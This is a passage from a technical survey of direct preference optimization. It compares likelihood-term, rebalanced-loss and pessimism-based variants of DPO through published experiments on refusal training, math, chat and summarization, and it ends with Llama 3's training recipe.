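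| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the term |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

Filtering raised the refusal rate more than the likelihood term did, even though the researchers had tuned the term's coefficient for the highest refusal rate. The chosen responses still became much less likely with filtering. A fall of 27.7 in log-probability makes a particular text about a trillion times less likely. But a model can word a refusal in many ways, so the lost probability could go to other refusals, and the higher refusal rate suggests that much of it did.

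These results support the displacement explanation's claim that similar pairs cause the harm, because removing those pairs prevented it with no change to the loss. But they undermine its idea that the chosen response's own probability is the quantity to protect, because the better remedy left that probability much lower.

The filtering result is also hard to explain by pessimism. The full dataset contains every pair in the filtered one, so it holds at least as much information about which responses are better. If DPO had failed because it had too little data to learn the reward, discarding 95% of the pairs should have made its results worse. Noisy labels don't explain the failure either. The reward model might have taught the model to comply by preferring the more helpful-sounding of two refusals, but the researchers got similar results when they broke ties at random. A defender of pessimism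 could still say that the model generalizes badly from pairs of two refusals and so overrates compliance, but this describes displacement in terms of reward.

Filtering also reduces the amount of training, which could explain part of its benefit. At a batch size of 32, one pass over the full dataset takes about 12 updates, while 5% of the data is about 18 pairs and fits in a single batch. The researchers had also picked the largest learning rate at which the loss still went down, which makes damage from extra updates more likely. But less training alone would leave the refusal rate near its starting point, and filtering raised it. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals, less than 30% of the data, also lowered refusals as much as training on the full dataset did. A run on 18 random pairs would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right ones.

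### Losses that rebalance the two pushes

Other researchers leave the data alone and change the loss. Pal and colleagues proposed an early version in 2024, DPO-Positive, which adds a penalty when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model. With $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-\hat r_l-\gamma\max(0,-\hat r_w)\big)$$

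where $\gamma$ sets the size of the penalty.

*Rethinking DPO* proposes Bounded-DPO, which replaces the trained model's probability of the rejected response with a mixture, $\pi_{\text{mix}}=m\,\pi_\theta+(1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The mixture can't go below $(1-m)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so lowering the rejected response's probability further soon has little effect on the loss. This floor also protects the chosen response. Training starts with $\pi_\theta=\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so if the loss on a pair never rises above its initial value, then $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l)$ never drops below $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$, and the chosen response keeps at least a fraction $1-m$ of its reference probability. With $m=0.5$, its log-probability can then fall by at most 0.69.

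Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_w-f\,\hat r_l\big)$$

Like the likelihood term, all three methods strengthen the upward push on the chosen response relative to the downward push on the rejected one. The gradient of each loss gives the ratio of the upward push to the downward push. By the gradient condition, a small step on a single pair raises the chosen response's probability when this ratio exceeds $\kappa$, which measures how much the push against the rejected response also lowers the chosen one.

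| Loss | Upward push divided by downward push |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1 |
| DPO+NLL | $1+c/(\beta s)$, which grows as $s$ shrinks |
| DPO-Positive | $1+\gamma$ while the chosen response is below its reference probability, otherwise 1 |
| DPO-Shift | $1/f$ |
| Bounded-DPO | $1+\dfrac{1-m}{m}\cdot\dfrac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}$, which grows as the rejected response loses probability |

These methods are therefore closer to adding a likelihood term than their formulas suggest. Bounded-DPO with $m=0.5$ starts at a ratio of 2, the same as a likelihood term with a relative weight of 1. Once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 3, the ratio is about 21, and the loss does little except raise the chosen response's probability. In DPO-Positive, the penalty stops as soon as the chosen response is back at its reference probability, so when $\kappa$ is above 1, the chosen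 response should stay near that level.

In a toy experiment in *Rethinking DPO*, researchers trained a tiny network on four prompts with four possible responses each, two of which never appeared in the preference data for that prompt. DPO-Positive kept the chosen response from losing probability, but on one prompt its probability barely changed. On some prompts, both DPO and DPO-Positive let the unseen responses become more probable, while DPO+NLL and Bounded-DPO suppressed them. Keeping the chosen response from losing probability was therefore not enough, because the probability taken from the rejected response could still go to unseen responses. The likelihood term directs it to the chosen response.

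The next table shows the methods' results on real language models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow explicit instructions.

| Benchmark and model | DPO | DPO+NLL | DPO-Positive | Bounded-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, 0.5B (total score) | 25.25 | 25.95 | 26.46 | 27.15 |
| IFEval, 7B (total score) | 72.73 | 73.53 | 72.46 | 74.28 |
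| GSM8K, 0.5B (% correct) | 27.45 | 26.91 | 29.04 | 29.95 |

Bounded-DPO leads in every row, but each result comes from a single run. IFEval has 541 prompts, so one accuracy score has a standard error of nearly 2 points, about as large as the widest gap between methods. On GSM8K, Bounded-DPO's lead of 2.5 points over DPO is about 1.5 standard errors. The differences between the protective methods are too small to rank them.

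Pang and colleagues gained 11.3 points on GSM8K from the likelihood term, but here it lowered the score by half a point, or seven problems. This experiment used a model 140 times smaller, took its preference data from a public collection instead of the model's own solutions, and ran SFT on the chosen responses first. SFT alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since Pang and colleagues reached the same accuracy with and without it. Whatever the cause, the large gain from the term does not automatically carry over to other mathematical training.

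### How sensitive is the coefficient?

*Rethinking DPO* supports its warning about the choice of coefficient by calculating that, at the common settings $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the likelihood term's gradient on the chosen response is at least ten times as large as DPO's. That is correct for a summed log-likelihood. Pang and colleagues used the same values with a length-normalized log-likelihood, whose gradient starts at a fifth of DPO's in the 100-token example. The warning therefore applies to the summed version, not to the length-normalized recipe that made these settings common.

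The paper also maps the loss for a pair in which the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. With likelihood coefficients of 0.01 and 0.1, the map looks like DPO's. At 1 it points towards a more probable chosen response, and at 10 the likelihood term dominates. The maps show which way training would first move, but not where it would end. With any positive coefficient, the loss is lowest when the chosen response has all the probability, and the same is true of Bounded-DPO.

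The researchers trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 epochs, with a coefficient of 1. DPO+NLL pushed the probability of the chosen responses towards 1 and moved the model far from the reference model, while Bounded-DPO and DPO-Positive kept it close. This is a severe test, since the model saw each of roughly 600 responses 100 times. The results show a risk of memorization in long runs on small datasets, but they don't show that normal training, with one to three epochs, has the same problem.

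Razin and colleagues' refusal training gives better evidence of sensitivity to the coefficient. They tried 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the best value was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. When they switched to Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which replaces DPO's logarithmic loss with a squared one, values below 10 had no noticeable effect, and they settled on 1,000 for both models. A coefficient that works in one recipe is therefore a poor guide for another, even if both papers write the term the same way.

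### A small shift and a collapse

The DPO-Shift experiments vary the protection of the chosen response in small steps, which helps show how much protection is best. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on UltraFeedback with fixed values of $f$ from 0.5 to 0.95, and with schedules that increased or decreased $f$ during training.

As expected, a smaller $f$ made the chosen responses more probable, but it also made the model worse at ranking the chosen response above the rejected one on held-out pairs. Before training, the researchers found that the gradients of the two responses had a positive inner product in 71.4% of the test pairs. Weakening the push against the rejected response therefore helps the chosen one in most pairs. However, at most 71.4% of the pairs can have a $\kappa$ above 1, and the true share is probably much lower.

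The table gives the models' MT-Bench scores, with GPT-4o as the judge. Plain DPO corresponds to $f=1$.

| $f$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

Strong protection made both models worse than plain DPO. Mild protection may have helped Llama, but no fixed value beat DPO on Qwen. Including the schedules, 7 of 16 settings beat DPO for Llama and 3 of 16 for Qwen, about what one would expect if mild protection made little difference. Llama's score dropped by 0.29 between $f=0.9$ and $f=0.95$, which is more than the best gain over DPO. Such a small change in the loss should have little effect, so the scores are probably noisy by about that much.

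Yang and colleagues also tried $f=1.05$ on Llama, and the model soon produced unreadable text. The reason follows from the loss. If training lowers both implicit rewards by the same amount $t$, the argument of the sigmoid changes by $(f-1)\,t$. With $f=0.95$ the argument falls by $0.05t$, so the loss penalizes lowering both rewards together. In plain DPO the argument does not change. With $f=1.05$ it rises by $0.05t$, so training can keep lowering the loss by making both responses less probable. This is the most direct evidence that a fall in both probabilities can destroy a model, and it supports the displacement explanation. It does not distinguish that explanation from pessimism, because both predict that a reversed term does harm on fixed data.

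With mild protection ($f=0.95$), the trained model had a perplexity of 4.5 on the chosen responses of held-out pairs, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so each token of a chosen response was on average about four times as likely. But at the same $f$, response quality as measured by MT-Bench was no higher than DPO's for either model.

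The researchers argue that MT-Bench misses the improvement, and ran a second comparison in which a judge model saw the dataset's answer and considered how close each model's response came to it. DPO-Shift consistently won when $f$ was near 1. But this judge rewards resemblance to the chosen responses, and the method increases that resemblance, so the result adds little evidence about quality. The researchers did not compare DPO-Shift with DPO+NLL.

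### Staying close to the reference model

Pipano and colleagues derived the SquaredPO loss by changing the divergence. Its implicit reward for a response with probability ratio $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is $\beta(\log t)/t$, where DPO has $\beta\log t$. The two rewards are similar near $t=1$ but very different elsewhere. SquaredPO's reward peaks at $t=e$, so the loss stops raising the chosen response's probability once it is 2.7 times that under the reference model. Below $t=1$, the reward falls very steeply as $t$ decreases. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO needs a gap of 50 between the two log-ratios for the sigmoid's argument to reach 5. Applied to the probabilities of whole responses, SquaredPO reaches 5 when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 2.9 and the chosen one's has not changed.

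This loss therefore limits displacement mostly by limiting how far either response has to move. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs and compared the results with DPO. They report less displacement, better resistance to overoptimization, and performance on standard tests that is competitive with DPO's. If the fall in the chosen response's probability were holding DPO back, one would expect better test results than these. The results suggest that the protection mainly makes long training safer. The reference model was also already a capable chat model, so it had less to gain.

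### When higher likelihood does not bring better answers

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested the link between chosen likelihood and quality. They trained two chat models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss (which falls to zero once the chosen response leads by a set margin), trying six settings of each loss's main parameter. During training they measured the likelihood of the chosen responses in a validation set. They also used a reward model's scores to estimate the probability that the model's answers to 433 prompts would beat those of GPT-3.5-Turbo.

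The best models gave the chosen responses a moderate probability. A curve with one bend fitted the relation between likelihood and win probability with about 25% less error than a straight line. Models with the widest likelihood gap between chosen and rejected responses did not win most often. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with falling win probabilities after about 1,000 steps.

This does not show that raising the chosen likelihood is useless. Early in training, a model is still close to its reference, so it assigns high probability to the chosen responses but has learned little from the preferences. Some of the high-likelihood, low-quality points probably come from such models. The points also come from checkpoints of the same runs, so they are not independent.

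To change the likelihood deliberately, Shi and colleagues tested four coefficients for the likelihood term at each of three values of $\beta$. When the term barely changed the likelihood of the chosen responses, the win probability also barely changed. When the term raised that likelihood, the model was still open to the same over-optimisation, and a higher likelihood could come with worse answers. They conclude that the term can be used to adjust the likelihood, but that the right level has to be found by other means. This fits the DPO-Shift results, which come from different models and a different judge, and in which the strongest protection also gave scores below plain DPO.

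The results also agree with Razin and colleagues' expectation that displacement is often benign in chat, where many answers are acceptable. The results are weaker evidence about mathematics or refusals. A reward model scored the answers, and reward models also make errors.

The benefit of a high chosen likelihood may depend on the kind of answer. In the same experiments, a higher chosen likelihood went with better recall of facts on the trivia-style question sets Natural Questions and TriviaQA, while a lower one went with more varied text. A question with one short correct answer leaves little room for useful variety, so a model that drifts from the chosen responses loses more there than on an open-ended request. Pang and colleagues' large gains on problems with a single correct result are consistent with this.

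Shi and colleagues also found a possible sign of when a fall in the probability of chosen responses stops being harmless. During training, they computed the entropy (a measure of unpredictability) over the ten most probable tokens. With DPO and IPO it first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the one in the win probability. A simple example shows how this pattern could arise. Suppose a model gives the next word of a chosen response a probability of 0.9 and one alternative 0.1. As the first probability falls to 0.5, the entropy rises from 0.47 to 1 bit. If it falls further to 0.1, the entropy returns to 0.47 bits, but the model now picks the alternative 90% of the time.

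The displacement explanation would predict this pattern if the harm began only once other words became more probable than those of the chosen response. The researchers suggest using the turn as a signal to stop training, or to adjust the likelihood term's coefficient during training. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising while quality fell, because probability moved to words outside the top ten. A developer would therefore also have to monitor the total probability of the top ten words.

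## Experiments that apply pessimism by other means

If the likelihood term helps because it makes a model cautious about uncertain rewards, other sources of caution should bring similar gains, and the gains should be largest where the data leave the rewards most uncertain. Mei and colleagues tested VPO, which adds a likelihood term to DPO when the training data are fixed and reverses the term's sign when training collects new judgements. Two other groups built pessimism into DPO in other ways, one by changing the penalty for moving away from the reference model and the other by training on the scores of separate reward models.

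### Simulated choices

Mei and colleagues began with two bandit problems, in which a policy chooses among a fixed list of actions with unknown rewards. The first had ten actions with random rewards between 0 and 1, and the policy had a separate adjustable score for each action. The second had 50 actions whose rewards depended on the situation through ten shared features. The reference policy was both the source of the compared actions and the imitation target, so the data necessarily covered the target.

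On fixed data, averaged over 50 runs, VPO came closer to the best policy than a baseline that fits rewards by maximum likelihood, as DPO does. Both improved as the number of comparisons grew, and VPO stayed ahead throughout.

The ten-action result is good evidence for pessimism because a step on one pair can't cause displacement there. When each action has its own score, the gradient condition for the chosen action works out to

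$$\|g_w\|^2-\langle g_w,g_l\rangle = 1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$$

which is always positive, so the chosen action gains probability. The added term also raised the likelihood of reference samples, whether or not they had won a comparison, and it still helped.

For example, suppose there are two actions, $a$ and $b$, which the reference policy picks equally often, $\beta=1$, and $a$ has won the only comparison. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy always picks $a$. Adding an imitation term on samples from the reference policy moves the minimum to where $a$ has probability $(1+\eta/2)/(1+\eta)$. Under the square-root rule $\eta=1/\sqrt N$, this probability is 75% after one comparison and 95% after 100 if $a$ wins them all.

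The simulation's settings make such caution valuable. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=1$, the best policy under the KL penalty picks the better of these two actions at most 73% of the time, so a policy that always picks one action is far from optimal. Mei and colleagues say they chose the values of $\beta$ to make the differences easier to see. Many other ways of shrinking extreme rewards would probably have helped too. Mei and colleagues don't mention retuning the coefficient for each amount of data, so the simulation doesn't test the square-root rule itself.

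### One-letter answers

The offline test on language models used ARC-Challenge. For each training question, Mei and colleagues paired the correct answer with each of the three wrong ones and used the correct answer as the imitation target. They trained Llama 2 chat models of 7 and 13 billion parameters and the smaller FLAN-T5-XL. They tried coefficients from 0.01 to 10 and chose 1, with $\beta=0.1$.

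VPO did better than DPO and IPO on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 of the 3,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady. Mei and colleagues plot the accuracies but give no figures for the gaps, so one can't compare them with the 2 points that the likelihood term added in Pang and colleagues' run on the same benchmark.

They interpret the steady accuracy as a sign of pessimism, but the design makes that hard to establish. The prompt asks for a single letter, and the three pairs for each question compare the correct answer with each of the other options, so the rewards of all four options are well known on the training questions. The only uncertain rewards are those for new questions and for text other than the four letters.

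The term is also very close to ordinary supervised learning here, because raising the likelihood of the correct letter is how one trains a classifier. If the code adds the term to each pair's loss, a coefficient of 1 gives a relative weight of $1/0.5=2$ at the start of training, ten times the figure in the worked example from the first section. For 3,000 pairs, the square-root rule would suggest a coefficient of about 0.02, though only up to an unknown factor. SFT on the correct letters might have done as well, but the baselines did not include it.

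### The reversed sign

The online experiments should be the most revealing ones, since only the pessimism explanation predicts that a negative coefficient can help.

With a suitable coefficient, the reversed term lowered total regret (the accumulated shortfall against the best policy) over a long run in the 10-action and 50-action problems. Regret was slightly higher during the first 100 rounds, as one would expect from exploration.

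For language models, Mei and colleagues reversed the sign of the log-likelihood term and applied it to the model's own rejected answers instead of the chosen responses. The DPO loss already lowers the likelihood of those rejected answers, so the term strengthens an existing push and does not act directly on the chosen responses. If the added push has a relative weight of $\rho'$, the chosen response gains probability only when $\kappa$ is below $1/(1+\rho')$. This makes displacement somewhat more likely, but the effect is much milder than that of a negative coefficient on the chosen responses. The choice also departs from the theory, which assumes a fixed calibration distribution that does not depend on the algorithm.

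In the first experiment, a small PaLM 2 model wrote summaries of Reddit posts, and a larger PaLM 2 model labelled them during training. VPO's win rate against the SFT model fluctuated more than that of DPO trained in the same way, but VPO was ahead by the end. VPO did better with a coefficient of 0.1 than with 0.01. The larger model also judged the results, so the win rate measures how well each method learned that model's preferences.

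The coefficient started at 0.1 and shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{1+\text{steps}}$. With $s=0.5$, this gives $\rho'=0.2$ on the first step, about 0.02 after 100 steps and 0.003 at the end of the 5,000 steps. If the improvement is real, it must come from the first few hundred steps or from a very small push that accumulates.

The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, with a separate model ranking new answers. The table gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate and the MT-Bench score after each round.

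| Round | AlpacaEval, DPO (%) | AlpacaEval, VPO (%) | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO led DPO by 2 points after the first round but had no lead after the third. A win rate of 22% on 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two methods are hard to tell apart. The comparison also favors VPO a little, because Mei and colleagues took the DPO figures from another group's paper and reported VPO's results with the better of two ways of ranking answers. Optimism did no visible harm in these runs, but they don't test the sign on which the explanations disagree.

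### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty with one that tracks reward uncertainty more closely. Suppose a reward function has a typical error of $\varepsilon$ on responses from the reference model, which wrote the preference data. Let $t=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ be the factor by which a policy changes a response's probability. The reward function's average error on the policy's own responses is then at most

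$$\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[t(y)]}$$

The expectation under the root is, up to a constant, the chi-squared divergence of the policy from the reference model. If the policy always writes one response that the reference model writes once in 100 samples, the expectation is 100 and the reward error can be ten times as large as usual. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model is only $\log 100$, about 4.6.

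Subtracting $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[t]$ from the reward therefore offsets the possible error. For any policy, the error minus this penalty is at most $\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$. A larger $\beta$ lowers this bound but keeps the model closer to its reference, even where the reward is right.

The resulting method, χPO, keeps some KL penalty so that the algebra of DPO still works. It changes one line of the DPO loss, replacing the implicit reward $\beta\log t$ with $\beta(t+\log t)$, and caps the reward gap at a fixed limit. In the theory section's example, a rare, overrated group of responses came to make up 69% of the output under the KL penalty, but it would make up 0.09% under χPO.

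The protection χPO gives depends on how rare the response is. If $c$ is overrated in the three-response example, where the reference model writes it 10% of the time, χPO still gives it 18% probability, the same as DPO. A likelihood term that imitates $a$ removes $c$ altogether.

#### What happens to the chosen response

Huang and colleagues use an example with four responses to show that overoptimization alone can lower the probability of well-supported responses. In one version, the reference model produces A 50% of the time, B and C 5% each, and D 40%. The true rewards are 0.5 for A, 1 for B, and 0 for C and D. The learner has only two candidate reward functions, the true one and one that swaps the rewards of B and C. If neither B nor C appears in the preference pairs, both candidates fit the data equally well.

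Suppose the learner picks the wrong one and $\beta=0.1$. DPO then gives C a probability of 94%, and A falls from 50% to 6%. Under χPO, A rises to 72% and C gets 26%. The average true reward is 0.03 for DPO, 0.36 for χPO and 0.30 for the reference model. A loses probability under DPO because the model overrates C, which is how Liu and colleagues explain displacement. χPO reverses that loss through pessimism, without a likelihood term.

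The likelihood term fails in this example because the reference model gives B and C the same probability, so the two candidate policies fit its samples equally well. The term would work if the learner could also use the average of the two reward functions. The policy for that average writes A 83% of the time and B and C 8% each, earns 0.50, and fits reference samples much better than either candidate. This is why the guarantee for DPO+NLL needs the convexity condition, and Huang and colleagues prove that the method can fail without it. But the learner here has only two possible models, far fewer than a network with billions of parameters can represent, so the example shows a gap in the guarantee more than a fault in practice.

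In actual training, χPO also rebalances the pushes on a pair. The upward push on the chosen response divided by the downward push on the rejected one is

$$\frac{1+t_w}{1+t_l}$$

where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the two responses' probability ratios. The value is 1 at the start, as in DPO, and grows if the chosen response gains. If both responses have lost probability, it lies between 1 and 2, and it returns to 1 when both have lost a great deal. So χPO can correct mild displacement early on, but it has no force that pulls a chosen response back once its probability has collapsed. Its results are therefore not a pure test of pessimism.

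#### Results on summaries

Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4o compare its output with a baseline's. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds.

| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 | 55.8 ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6 | 50.3 ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6 | 38.0 ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6 | 14.7 ± 3.9 |
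| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3 | 3.4 ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the methods perform equally well. χPO does far better when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak, though its performance also fell by 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at the larger $\beta$.

The same $\beta$ means a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, which partly explains the gap at $\beta = 0.005$. Comparing each method at its own best $\beta$ would show whether pessimism improves the best achievable model or mainly makes results less sensitive to the settings. The first row suggests that it mainly reduces sensitivity.

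### Training on a set of reward models

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, trace DPO's trouble to the labels. If one response always beats another in the data, the Bradley-Terry model fits best with an infinite reward gap, and no value of $\beta$ prevents DPO from heading there. They first train an ordinary reward model $r$ on the pairs, and then train the language model so that its implicit reward reproduces the gaps:

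$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-[\hat r_\theta(x,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_2)]\big)^2$$

The targets are finite, so training on a pair stops when the gap between the two responses' log-ratios matches its target. This limits displacement but doesn't remove it, because the loss still fixes only the gap. For a pair with $\kappa=1.4$ whose rejected gradient is twice as long as the chosen one, the chosen response loses about 0.18 in log-probability for every unit the gap widens, if the gradients stay that way. With $\beta=0.1$ and a target reward gap of 1, the log-ratio gap stops at 10, and the chosen response has lost 1.8. DPO would keep widening the gap, and by the time its sigmoid argument reached 5, the gap would be 50 and the chosen response would have lost 9.1.

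Fisch and colleagues add pessimism to distillation by using several plausible reward models and looking for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the reference model. They prove that, among the policies that are each optimal for one of the reward models, this is the one with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. In practice, they train each batch on whichever reward model best matches the current implicit reward, with that KL divergence as a penalty.

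The penalty is a likelihood term that trains the model to imitate the reference model's own samples. Fisch and colleagues also tested it with plain DPO and no reward model. That test is close to an experiment that changes the imitation target, which could distinguish between the two explanations.

#### Biased samples of preferences

They trained a reward model on human judgements of summaries, then used its judgements as ground truth to relabel every pair and grade the final models. It preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Every label matched the reward model's judgement, but the selection of pairs misrepresented how length relates to quality.

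When longer summaries won at most half the time in the sample, every method with distillation beat DPO and IPO. The best method was generally distillation from five reward models, each trained on a subset in which longer summaries won a different share of the time. When longer summaries won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. Pessimism therefore helped most when the sample was most misleading, as the pessimism explanation predicts.

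Other parts of the result fit that explanation less well. Distillation without any pessimism already improved on DPO. DPO with only the KL penalty did no better than the distillation methods, and Fisch and colleagues conclude that the distillation loss itself matters a great deal. The five-model set's success also relied on knowing the bias in advance, because its members differed in exactly the property that the researchers had distorted. A set of checkpoints from one reward model's training gave no gain. The policy often followed the member whose length bias was opposite to that of the training data, so the set may have worked by undoing the bias.

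The failure of the KL penalty alone is weak evidence against the likelihood term, because Pang and colleagues' term was stronger and trained the model to imitate correct solutions. The KL penalty's coefficient rose from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training, which with $\beta=1$ gives it a relative weight of at most 0.02 when $s$ is 0.5.

On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with no artificial bias added, distillation from the set of reward models won 65.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, compared with 64.2% for DPO. Directly against DPO, it won 49.7% and lost 46.9%. Distillation from a single reward model tied with DPO, at 48.2% each.

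These gains, like χPO's at the usual setting, are no larger than the modest gains Liu and colleagues found from the likelihood term on chat data. Neither group ran DPO+NLL as a baseline or tested mathematical reasoning, where the likelihood term gained 11 points, so it is unknown whether these forms of pessimism could match that gain.

### Quality at a given distance

A method can resist overoptimization by producing better answers at the same distance from the reference model, or by moving away from that model more slowly. If it only moves more slowly, stopping DPO earlier would work just as well. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues' definition of overoptimization lets us distinguish the two cases because it measures quality against KL divergence.

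Huang and colleagues measured win rate and KL divergence from the reference model over two epochs of training on summarization. DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then fell. χPO's win rate kept rising until it levelled off, and at the same $\beta$ χPO stayed much closer to the reference model. Because they plot win rate and KL divergence separately against training time, the curves show that χPO diverges less, but not directly whether it has a higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

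The nearest equivalent for the likelihood term is VPO's steady accuracy on ARC-Challenge, which Mei and colleagues plot against training steps. Plotting it against KL divergence would show whether the term changes the course of training or only delays it. A delay is plausible, at least on chat data, because Shi and colleagues found that models trained with the term can still be over-optimised.

### An experiment that would decide

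None of these experiments varies the amount of training data for a language model and retunes the coefficient of a likelihood term each time. The bandit simulations vary the amount of data, but with no reported retuning. Fisch and colleagues vary how representative the pairs are, but use 30,000 pairs and the same penalty schedule each time.

A suitable experiment would use math problems with checkable answers, where the term's effect is large enough to measure. It would run the theory section's test of dataset size (a sixteenth, a quarter and all of the problems) with two imitation targets. One is the chosen responses, and the other is new correct solutions to the same problems, written by the same model and not included in any pair. The two targets are equally good and the data cover them equally well, so pessimism predicts the same benefit from both. Samples from the reference model would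 be a worse second target because many would be wrong, so they would be expected to help less under either explanation.

Testing a coefficient of zero and seven others spaced by factors of two, with three seeds for each, would take 144 runs, or 135 if the two targets share the runs at zero. That is feasible for a model of about 1 billion parameters. At regular checkpoints, one would record accuracy, the chosen responses' log-probability and the KL divergence from the reference model. One further comparison would sort pairs by similarity, and another would reverse the sign during data collection.

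| Change | If pessimism explains the benefit | If preventing displacement explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as many pairs | Best coefficient halves and the benefit shrinks | Little change |
| Fresh correct solutions as the target | Same benefit | Smaller benefit, unless they closely resemble the chosen responses |
| More similar pairs, equal coverage | Little change | Larger benefit |
| Negative coefficient on chosen responses in all rounds but the last | Little harm, perhaps a gain | Harm |

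In the first row's experiment, a model trained for a fixed number of steps sees each pair 16 times as often in the smallest dataset as in the largest, so memorization could change the best coefficient for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. Keeping the same pairs and varying the number of judgements on each avoids this problem. An oracle reward model like the one Fisch and colleagues used could supply one noisy judgement per pair in one run and 16 in another. More judgements reduce the uncertainty about rewards without changing how similar the responses are.

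The second row tests only the narrow version of the displacement explanation, in which the chosen response's own probability matters. In the broader version, the harm comes from probability that fails to reach any correct solution, so fresh solutions should help as much as chosen ones. The number of verdicts would still distinguish the broader version from pessimism.

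## What developers of large models report

Developers of large models have mostly had to decide without experiments of this kind whether to use the likelihood term. Their technical reports give their choices and stated reasons, but each describes a finished model in which many things changed at once. Unless the developers also trained the same model without the term, we can't tell whether the term caused any improvement.

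### Llama 3

Meta trained Llama 3, its 2024 family of models with up to 405 billion parameters, with DPO after SFT. It set $\beta=0.1$ and added the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response to the loss with a coefficient of 0.2. Meta says the term stabilizes training by maintaining the desired formatting and keeping the log-probability of the chosen responses from falling. It cites Pang and colleagues and the work on DPO-Positive, but reports no comparison with a model trained without the term.

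Meta also doesn't say whether it divides the log-likelihood by the length of the response. It calls the term similar to the one in Pang and colleagues' method, which suggests that it does. At 284 tokens, the average response length in Meta's preference data, the term's relative weight at the start of training is 0.014 with the division and 4 without it. A weight of 4 would make the DPO stage close to SFT.

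Meta's choice of data may also have limited displacement. Annotators rated how strongly they preferred one response to the other on a four-level scale, and Meta kept only pairs rated at the top two levels. This probably removed many pairs of nearly identical responses, which cause the most displacement according to Razin and colleagues.

Meta also changed the DPO loss by leaving formatting tokens out of the log-probabilities of both responses. These tokens mark who is speaking and where a response ends. Including them could make the model repeat text at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Meta suspects this happens because both responses contain these tokens, so DPO tries to make the same token more likely in one response and less likely in the other.

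Yuan and colleagues found the same conflict in verdicts with a shared ending. The push on a token is stronger in the response where the model gives it a lower probability. Suppose the model gives the end marker a probability of 0.99 after the chosen response and 0.8 after the rejected one. The upward push on the marker's score is then proportional to 0.01 and the downward push to 0.2. If the update carries over fully from one context to the other, the model becomes less likely to stop, which could lead to repetition. If the probabilities are swapped, the marker's score rises and the model could stop too early. This conflict could arise in any pair, since formatting tokens give every pair a shared ending.

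Masking the formatting tokens removes DPO's direct effect on them, but their probabilities can still drift when training on other tokens changes shared parameters. A likelihood term that includes the formatting tokens would correct this drift, because it trains the model to end a chosen response where that response ends. Meta describes the masking as a change to the DPO loss, so its likelihood term may well include these tokens. If it does, some of the benefit in Llama 3 comes from a few tokens per response.

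Other researchers have since applied masking more widely. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) removes frequent tokens of any kind from the preference score but keeps them in the model's context.

### Nemotron-4 and Hunyuan-Large

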